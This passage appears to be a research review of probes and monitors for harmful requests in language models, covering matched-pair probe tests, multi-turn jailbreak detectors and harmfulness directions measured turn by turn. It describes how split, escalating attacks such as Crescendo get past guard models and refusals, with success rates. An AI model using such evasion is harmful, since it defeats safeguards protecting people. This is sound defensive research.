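A topic and an action can also be harmless apart and harmful together. Security teams analyse malicious software and companies deploy software, but deploying malicious software is an attack. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can make this distinction with 450 pairs of short requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work.

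Schwarz fitted the probes on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Each probe takes the maximum of every entry over the request's tokens and computes a linear score. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. The table shows the results of applying these probes, unchanged, to the main set of 70 pairs.

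| Model | AUROC, ordinary test data | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Matched harmless requests blocked | XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% |

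The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests by flagging most requests on the same topics, including harmless ones. An operator could easily overlook this when looking at the XSTest results (last column), because the probes blocked almost none of those prompts, which are also harmless but sound dangerous.

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83–93% of pairs. But a harmless request on one topic often outscored a harmful request on another, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose the threshold using other matched pairs, the rates of missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones averaged 23–33%. Three other types of classifier, trained on the same ordinary data, made the opposite mistake of missing too many harmful requests. They caught only 20.0–67.1% of them, though they blocked at most 21.4% of the matched harmless ones.

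The training data explain these failures better than dilution, distance or the proof. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs, reading the last token of the request in three of the models, AUROC on new pairs rose to 0.980–0.995. Classifiers trained on the main set also reached 0.930–0.982 on two other sets of pairs. Dilution and distance can't explain the failures because every request in the main set was at most 64 tokens long, and the proof doesn't cover taking the maximum of each entry.

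This recovery is weak evidence that the last state combines topic and action, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.955 when trained on the same matched pairs. Adding the hidden states to text-only classifiers brought no measurable gain. The pairs evidently still differ in vocabulary, so the probes could have succeeded without detecting any combination of topic and action.

Schwarz also points out that the right answer can depend on facts that aren't in the request, such as whether a security tester has permission to attack a network. Better integration won't help in such cases, because a hidden state can't contain a fact that the conversation doesn't reveal.

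### Joining the turns outside the model

The trajectory monitors described earlier track the monitored model's own states from turn to turn. A separate detector can instead read the text and combine information across messages itself. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the security company Zscaler. A small language model first converts each message separately into a summary vector. A second transformer then attends across these vectors and can also attend to individual tokens in any message.

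The group trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to do the same job, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%.

One of the group's comparisons illustrates the pooling proof in practice. They replaced the second transformer with a plain average of the message summaries, followed by a linear classifier. This caught 75.56% of attacks and flagged 4.62% of harmless conversations. An average can pass a threshold only if at least one of the averaged scores does, so every attack it caught contained a message that the classifier would have flagged on its own. About three-quarters of the test attacks could therefore be caught without combining messages.

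The full detector's 16.5-point gain may come partly from combining messages and partly from no longer diluting one suspicious message among many harmless ones. A version that kept only the highest-scoring message would help separate these effects. Only 2,095 of the 48,339 attacks in the training data, about 4%, split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions.

The detector keeps at most the 24 latest messages and 256 tokens from each, so it would discard an early court order in a longer conversation. Its false-positive rate is low for a benchmark in which 42% of conversations are attacks, but if one in a thousand conversations in ordinary traffic were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 2,800 false alarms for every 92 attacks caught.

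### The turn that completes the harm

A verdict on a whole conversation doesn't show when its parts together became dangerous. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define that moment as the first turn at which delivering the model's reply would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. The definition includes the reply because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on how much detail the model gives.

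The group built a dataset of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued each harmful goal over several turns, and after each reply, a language model judged whether the information was now sufficient to achieve it. The same system produced the harmless conversations from legitimate goals that used similar technical terms.

The group then built TurnGate by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read the conversation so far and the proposed reply, then pass or block the reply. Its training included a reinforcement learning stage that rewards blocking at the completing turn and penalises blocks that come too early, too late or in harmless conversations. The last three columns of the table divide up the harmful conversations.

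| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the completing turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, given the conversation and proposed reply | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, given only the user's messages | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
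| Qwen3-4B, trained on turn labels before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard 3 missed almost everything, even though it received the whole conversation and the reply. TurnGate did far better, so a 4-billion-parameter transformer can learn to reach this verdict from a transcript, and the state from which it produces the verdict must contain it. But TurnGate, like guard models, learned this through training that an ordinary chat model doesn't get.

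Labels made a large difference. A monitor trained on whole-conversation labels missed few attacks but blocked 39.1% of harmless conversations, much as Kulkarni found with activation monitors. The value of seeing the reply is less clear. Shen and colleagues argue that it is essential, yet GPT-5.2 caught more attacks when it received only the user's messages, though it also made twice as many false blocks. The fairest comparison would be with a version of TurnGate trained without the reply, but the main results don't include one.

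TurnGate blocked 40.9% of the harmful conversations before the completing turn. It may have inferred the goal from the parts so far, or it may have responded to the subject or the attacker's style. Its results on unfamiliar subjects suggest that subject matters a good deal:

| Trained on | Tested on | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% |
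| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% |

Misses more than doubled in both directions, though Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate. TurnGate also weakened against attackers who could adapt to its decisions. They succeeded 26% of the time when allowed a small number of attempts and close to 68% when allowed five times as many.

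Not every conversation in the dataset is a pure case of combined harm. In the group's example, a user asks two questions about securing cryptocurrency payments and then asks how to use the same measures on a phishing site. The last message is openly harmful, but both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, missed it.

### Models that combine the parts and still answer

A chat model's refusals provide another test. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave 15 models 100 harmful requests in two forms. Each request was either stated outright in a single passage or implied by several passages together, none of which stated it in full. The final question was neutral in both forms.

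This design separates retaining a harmful passage from combining harmless-looking ones. The table shows the average share of safe outcomes over all the models.

| Surrounding text | Request stated outright | Two parts | Three linked parts | Four parts with a missing link to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

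Adding 64,000 tokens of other text to an explicit request lowered the average share of safe outcomes by only 5 points, while splitting the request lowered it by 40 to 48 points even with no added text. For these models, then, combining the parts was a much bigger problem than length. Results varied widely by model. With four parts and 64,000 tokens, the share of safe outcomes was 78% for GPT-5.2, 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro.

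Failure to understand the request can't explain the fall. The group counted an attack as successful only if a judge gave the answer the highest score for fulfilling the original harmful request, and a model could hardly earn that score without working out the request. The models also reconstructed harmless requests accurately from similar parts, and where the parts appeared in the text made little difference.

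So the models often combined the parts and answered the full request instead of refusing it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model had already represented the full request at the last input position or pieced it together while writing, because the text of its answer would look the same either way.

### When the parts come together

Some of the best evidence on timing comes from monitors that read both the prompt and the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes safeguards Anthropic developed for its Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that harm split into fragments across the prompt often becomes detectable only after the model starts to reply, because the reply tends to put the fragments back together.

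This finding concerns classifiers that read text, so it doesn't show that the last input state lacked the combined meaning, which may have been present in a form that no text classifier could detect. But the finding is consistent with the possibility that a model combines some parts only when its answer requires it. In either case, a monitor that checks again during the reply has a simpler task, because it no longer has to combine the parts itself. It may need to be refitted to read the reply. Chua and colleagues constructed separate harmfulness and refusal directions from reply tokens instead of assuming that the directions from the prompt would also work there.

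*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an AI agent can infer a harmful goal from some of the parts and commit to it before receiving the rest. Some of TurnGate's early blocks may therefore have been sound judgments about where the conversation was heading.

Models that reason in writing have far more room to combine parts after the prompt ends, because later positions can attend to each written step. If a model writes that the man under the court order is asking how to find the nurse, the harm is contained in one sentence, and later activations only have to retain it. This would explain why reasoning solved the crossed rules when single-pass detectors did not. Fu and colleagues also found that increasing reasoning effort made models refuse more split requests, apparently because they recognised the harmful intent more often, though unsafe answers remained.

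Written reasoning also affects when refusal forms. *First Token Matters* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on harmful requests, using a refusal direction shared by both. The reasoning models partly kept the refusal signal while processing the prompt. Their signal then fell sharply at the first generated token, while the ordinary models' signal stayed strong. A probe on the last input position could therefore detect a refusal signal in a model that then doesn't refuse.

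*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals through the model's reasoning. Harmfulness stayed readable above chance at every sampled point in the reasoning, although it weakened in the middle and recovered where the answer began. The MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer, compared with 13.94 when reasoning was switched off.

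The reasoning text still affects the outcome, as the steering experiments described earlier showed. *Beyond a Single Direction* gives these figures for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Steering towards compliance | Written reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

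These are results from one model, and the requests were openly harmful, so they don't show how reasoning combines harmless parts.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, a detector that tracks harmfulness across a model's layers before the reply begins. HERALD still worked on the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B but, by the paper's own account, would not detect a prompt whose harm becomes clear only after extended reasoning. To detect such prompts, a monitor would have to read the model's hidden states again during the reasoning or at the start of the answer.

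## Harmfulness measured turn by turn in three kinds of attack, September 2026

In September 2026, Husieva and Alvarez ran three kinds of multi-turn attack on three open models and measured how well activations at the end of each user message separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. The separation improved as the conversations went on. If those activations already reflected where a conversation was heading, a monitor would have less need to check again during the reply. In 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues had found an apparently opposite trend, in which a harmful answer looked more harmless as they restored more of the conversation before it.

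### How the experiment worked

Husieva and Alvarez used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacks were Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, and GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Each attack program made 20 attempts at each goal, with up to ten turns per attempt.

The directions came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful goals that each have a harmless partner on the same topic. The pair subtracted the state for each harmless goal from the state for its harmful partner:

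harmfulness direction = average over pairs of (harmful state − harmless state)

A pair about chemistry has chemistry on both sides, so the subtraction should remove it. If the goals were unmatched, the direction might partly separate chemistry from cooking. The protection comes from matching the goals, because averaging the differences within pairs gives the same result as subtracting one side's average from the other's.

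They computed one harmfulness direction from goals sent as single messages and one from each attack program's conversations, at eight layers. They also computed directions for attack outcome by comparing harmful conversations that ended in success with those that ended in failure.

For testing, they took 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection, WildJailbreak. They used OpenAI's moderation service to find the most harmful candidates and kept only goals that were relatively unlike those in JailbreakBench, so a direction could not do well just by recognising familiar goals. With only 50 goals of each kind, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, if repeated attempts at the same goal add little new information.

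They also varied what the model received before the current message:

- With the *full* history, it received the whole conversation so far.
- With the history *absent*, it received only the current message. If the separation falls, the state had been drawing on earlier turns.
- With *neutral* context, harmless text took the place of the earlier turns. This separates the effect of what those turns contained from the effect of having any earlier text.
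- With *compressed* context, the model received a compressed version of the conversation, which tests whether the content is enough without the full sequence of turns.

The neutral condition is a useful addition, since Bullwinkel and colleagues had no comparison with unrelated earlier turns.

### What changed over the turns

Harmful and harmless conversations were much easier to separate in later turns than in early ones, in all three models and with all three attack programs. Separation was highest with the full history and in the middle to late layers. Husieva and Alvarez compared early and late stages using the median AUROC across layers, so the trend doesn't depend on picking the layer where it looks best.

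Llama and Qwen had a system prompt telling them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, which might have made harm easier to read from their states. Gemma, whose template has no place for a system prompt, showed the same trend.

This is direct evidence that states at the end of a user's message carry information from earlier turns in a form that a linear probe can read. Removing the history made a difference, so the states don't depend only on the latest message. Neutral text did not work as well as the real conversation, so the content of the earlier turns matters too.

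Each direction worked best on conversations from its own attack program, and transfer between programs was especially limited for X-Teaming. Directions from different programs had fairly low cosine similarity, but a direction from one program often separated another program's conversations moderately well.

Those two results are compatible. Suppose harmful and harmless states lie 4 standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction. A borrowed direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the best one would still separate them by 1.2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.80, while a refitted direction would separate them nearly perfectly.

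Husieva and Alvarez suggest that different attacks follow different directions through a broader region that represents harm. Alternatively, each direction may mix a shared harm component with the style of one attack program. If the harm and style components are equally long, and the styles are unrelated to each other and to harm, the directions for two attacks have a cosine of 0.5. If the style component is twice as long, the cosine falls to 0.2. The measured pattern is consistent with both explanations.

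### More explicit messages, and fewer conversations

Escalating attacks become more openly harmful as they go on, and in ActorAttack especially, the harmful material appears only late. A probe that responded only to the latest message would therefore also improve from turn to turn. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that roughly the last half of the user's messages was enough, on average, to recover the progress of a multi-turn attack, so late messages may carry much of the harm themselves.

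The full history gave better separation than the current message alone, so explicit late messages can't be the whole explanation. But removing the history also removes whatever the latest message refers to, such as the weapon that "them" refers to in "How did they make them?" Restoring the earlier questions restores the topic, which might be enough to raise the score. A test of combined harm would need late messages that look harmless even when the topic is known, like the question about the clinic's staff exit, but escalating attacks don't usually end with such messages.

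The mix of conversations can also change from turn to turn. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks with a limit of eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. Of the 2,926 attacks that reached a sixth turn, 21.9% succeeded.

If the attacks that Husieva and Alvarez ran ended in a similar way, their late turns came largely from attacks that the model was resisting, and harm may be easiest to detect in those conversations. Harmless goals are easy to satisfy, so the harmless conversations may have ended early, leaving only a few unusual ones to compare against. Following the same conversations from first turn to last would remove this problem.

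Refusals in the history could have a similar effect. Crescendo deletes refused turns from the conversation before it continues. If the other two programs leave refusals in place, a later state could reflect the model's earlier refusal instead of how harmful the user's messages are.

### Topic and disguise

The harmful and harmless training goals had matched topics, but the test goals did not. The harmless test goals include the entry fees for the Grand Canyon, how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag and Scrooge McDuck's net worth. The harmful ones include routes for smuggling ivory and ways to manipulate cryptocurrency prices. A direction that responded to the topic of crime could separate many of these without detecting harmful intent.

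A few labels are also doubtful. The harmful goals include a recipe for food made with marijuana and a graphic description of a battlefield injury. The harmless ones include a message from someone wondering what would happen if they vanished, which could be a sign of distress. Doubtful labels would tend to lower the measured separation, so they don't explain the rise.

Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. Husieva and Alvarez ran both harmful and harmless training goals through the attack programs, so GPT-4o wrote the messages for both. But asking for the entry fee to a national park requires no disguise, while harmful goals call for fictional framing, historical detours and indirect questions. A probe could learn to detect those techniques instead of the harm.

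Probes on single prompts are prone to this kind of mistake. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on last-token states, which they assumed integrate the whole prompt. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of test prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had scored 99.5% on ordinary test data correctly classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%.

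The probe had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually worded. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on ordinary test data. In Husieva and Alvarez's experiment, matched pairs reduce the risk that a probe learns wording, but only to the extent that the attacker words both sides of a pair alike.

Another study controlled for topic in conversations. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks and read a hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B at each turn, just before the reply. A small network turned the state into a risk score, and the monitor added up the evidence:

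new total = max(0, old total + log-odds of risk − usual log-odds in harmless conversations)

Suppose turns in harmless conversations usually have log-odds of −2, a risk of about 12%, and each turn of an attack has log-odds of −1.5, about 18%. No single turn looks alarming, but the total excess over −2 grows by 0.5 per turn and reaches an alarm level of 2 at the fourth turn.

In unclear cases, the monitor also predicted how its scores would change if the user continued with typical attack or harmless messages. On three benchmarks, it separated attacks from harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.915 and a false-positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0%. It flagged attacks an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied.

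So Qwen's states still carried a usable signal when the topic provided little information. The result doesn't show that the last state alone was enough, because the monitor kept its own running total outside the model. Conversations on the same topic could also differ in attack style.

### Attack success as a stand-in for refusal

Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the model still represents harm during multi-turn attacks but that this representation has little connection with refusal, so the attacks do not succeed by suppressing the representation. They base this partly on the finding that harmfulness directions aligned only weakly with what the paper calls refusal-related directions. The refusal-related directions also separated their two classes less well than the harmfulness directions did, and varied more from layer to layer.

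These directions don't measure refusal, according to the paper's appendix. A judge scored the final reply of each harmful conversation from 0 to 1, and the whole conversation counted as a successful attack if the score was at least 0.5. An attack can fail without a refusal, such as when the model answers vaguely. Some of the test goals ask for images or videos, which these models can't produce even when they don't refuse.

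The outcome label is also a poor guide to early turns. In an attack that succeeds at the eighth turn, the model's second reply is probably the same kind of harmless reply it gives in an attack that fails. Harmfulness directions stabilised earlier than the outcome directions, and Husieva and Alvarez suggest that models may represent a conversation as harmful well before the attack succeeds. But an outcome label that fits early turns poorly would also make the outcome directions stabilise later.

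An attack's success also depends on its goal. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Crescendo's success rate against the ordinary Llama model ranged from 23.5% for one goal to 100% for another. A direction in activation space from failed to successful attacks may therefore partly separate subjects the model discusses freely from those it avoids.

Errors in an estimated direction also lower its cosine with other directions. If the estimated outcome direction is the true direction plus an equally long error, perpendicular to both the true direction and the harmfulness direction, a true cosine of 0.5 with harmfulness would appear as about 0.35. Weak alignment is still some evidence against the simplest account, in which an attack fails whenever the harm signal is strong. If that account were right, the outcome direction should point clearly away from harmfulness.

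The rising separation doesn't show that the harm signal is as strong as it is for a direct request. AUROC measures how well the signal separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, so the signal could rise from turn to turn and still stay below the level at which the model refuses. A more relevant measurement would compare the signal in successful attacks only with the signal in direct requests for the same goals.

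Husieva and Alvarez describe their analyses as correlational, since they did not change the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changed. They name steering and patching as next steps. One such test would add the harmfulness direction at the last turn of a successful attack. If the model then refused, a weak harm signal would be a plausible reason for the attack's success. If it still answered, the harm signal would probably matter less to its refusals than the 2025 researchers supposed.

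### Which token the result applies to

The paper is inconsistent about which token harmfulness can be read from. The abstract reports the rising separation at the end-of-turn token, the template marker that closes the user's message. But the paper's description of the directions takes harmfulness from the last token of the message and uses the end-of-turn token only for the outcome of the attack.

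The two tokens are adjacent, but the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that even a small shift can matter, so an operator building a monitor on the new result would have to test both.

Both tokens come before the markers that the templates normally add to open the model's reply. Refusal may be easiest to read at the last of these markers, so the outcome directions may have been weak partly because Husieva and Alvarez read them a few tokens too early. Because they read before that last marker, their results also don't directly describe the state from which the model predicts the first word of its reply.

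### Why the 2025 readings fell

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | Every token of the final answer | Last token of the user's message and the end-of-turn token |
| Probe training | Single exchanges | Single messages and multi-turn attacks |
| Models | Llama-3-8B, with and without circuit breakers | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B |
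| Conversations | Five successful attacks | Successful and failed attacks, plus harmless conversations |
| Measure | Share of answer tokens that a probe labels harmful | Separation between harmful and harmless conversations |
| Effect of more turns | Usually falls | Rises |
| Effect of compressing the conversation | Almost none when all of it goes into one message | Lower separation than with the full history |

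The opposite trends most likely come from the probe's training data. Husieva and Alvarez found that harmfulness directions from conversations often lined up poorly with those from single prompts. A probe trained on single exchanges would lose much of the signal as turns accumulate, while a direction fitted on conversations could pick it up. This would be a case of the rotation described earlier, although a change in the attacker's style could produce the same pattern.

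The difference in measures could produce opposite trends even without a rotation. Suppose harmful conversations average 2 on a direction at the first turn and harmless ones average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. By the last turn, the averages have fallen to 0 and −3. With a threshold of 1, the share of harmful conversations that a monitor flags falls from 84% to 16%. Yet the gap between the averages has tripled, and the AUROC has risen from 0.76 to 0.98. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no harmless conversations of similar length, so they could have seen the fall but not the rise in AUROC.

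The choice of conversations also matters. All five attacks in the 2025 study had succeeded against a model with an extra defence, so the harm in them may be unusually hard to read. The later study included attacks that failed. The position of the states could also contribute, since those in the middle of an answer may keep less information about the user's aims than those at the end of the user's message.

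The results on compression don't conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed only the markers between turns, so their result doesn't show that a model can lose part of the conversation without effect.

Researchers could measure how much each difference contributes by running both kinds of probe on the same conversations, at the end of each message and during the answer. Until they do, the 2025 result is better evidence that probes trained on single exchanges fail on conversations than that models stop representing the harm.

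### Other tests of the conversation history

Seeing more of the conversation doesn't help every detector. In another September 2026 study, Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe, a gradient-based detector, with the same Llama and Qwen models that Husieva and Alvarez used. On human-written attacks against Llama, scoring each user message separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81. Joining all the user's messages into one input lowered it to 0.74. On Qwen, joining them raised it slightly, from 0.56 to 0.59, but both scores are not much better than guessing.

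GradSafe's fixed reference comes from single unsafe prompts, which could explain why extra turns hurt its performance on Llama. But a reference built from conversations didn't help in a trial with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations. The AUROC was 0.75 with the new reference and 0.78 with the old one. The trial was too small to say much about refitting in general.

In November 2026, a test using only text showed a clearer benefit from including earlier messages. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tuned a separate sentence encoder to place harmful and harmless inputs far apart, then classified new inputs by their distance from typical examples of each class. On attacks that spread coded instructions over several messages, the detector's accuracy was 77.2% when it received only the current message at each turn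 and 89.3% when it received all the user's messages so far.

The harmless examples in that test include conversations with alarming words but innocent goals, so vocabulary alone is a less reliable clue. The result shows that the earlier messages contained useful evidence and that a small encoder could combine it with the latest message. It doesn't show whether a chat model's own states combine evidence this way, because the encoder was trained for this task.

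A monitor can also prompt the chat model to judge the input. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) follows the user's message with an instruction to classify the request, then reads the model's state after that instruction. This made probes transfer better to new data in tests designed to limit misleading cues. The paper does not claim that the probe reads true harmfulness, because the added instruction is itself a pattern that a probe could rely on.
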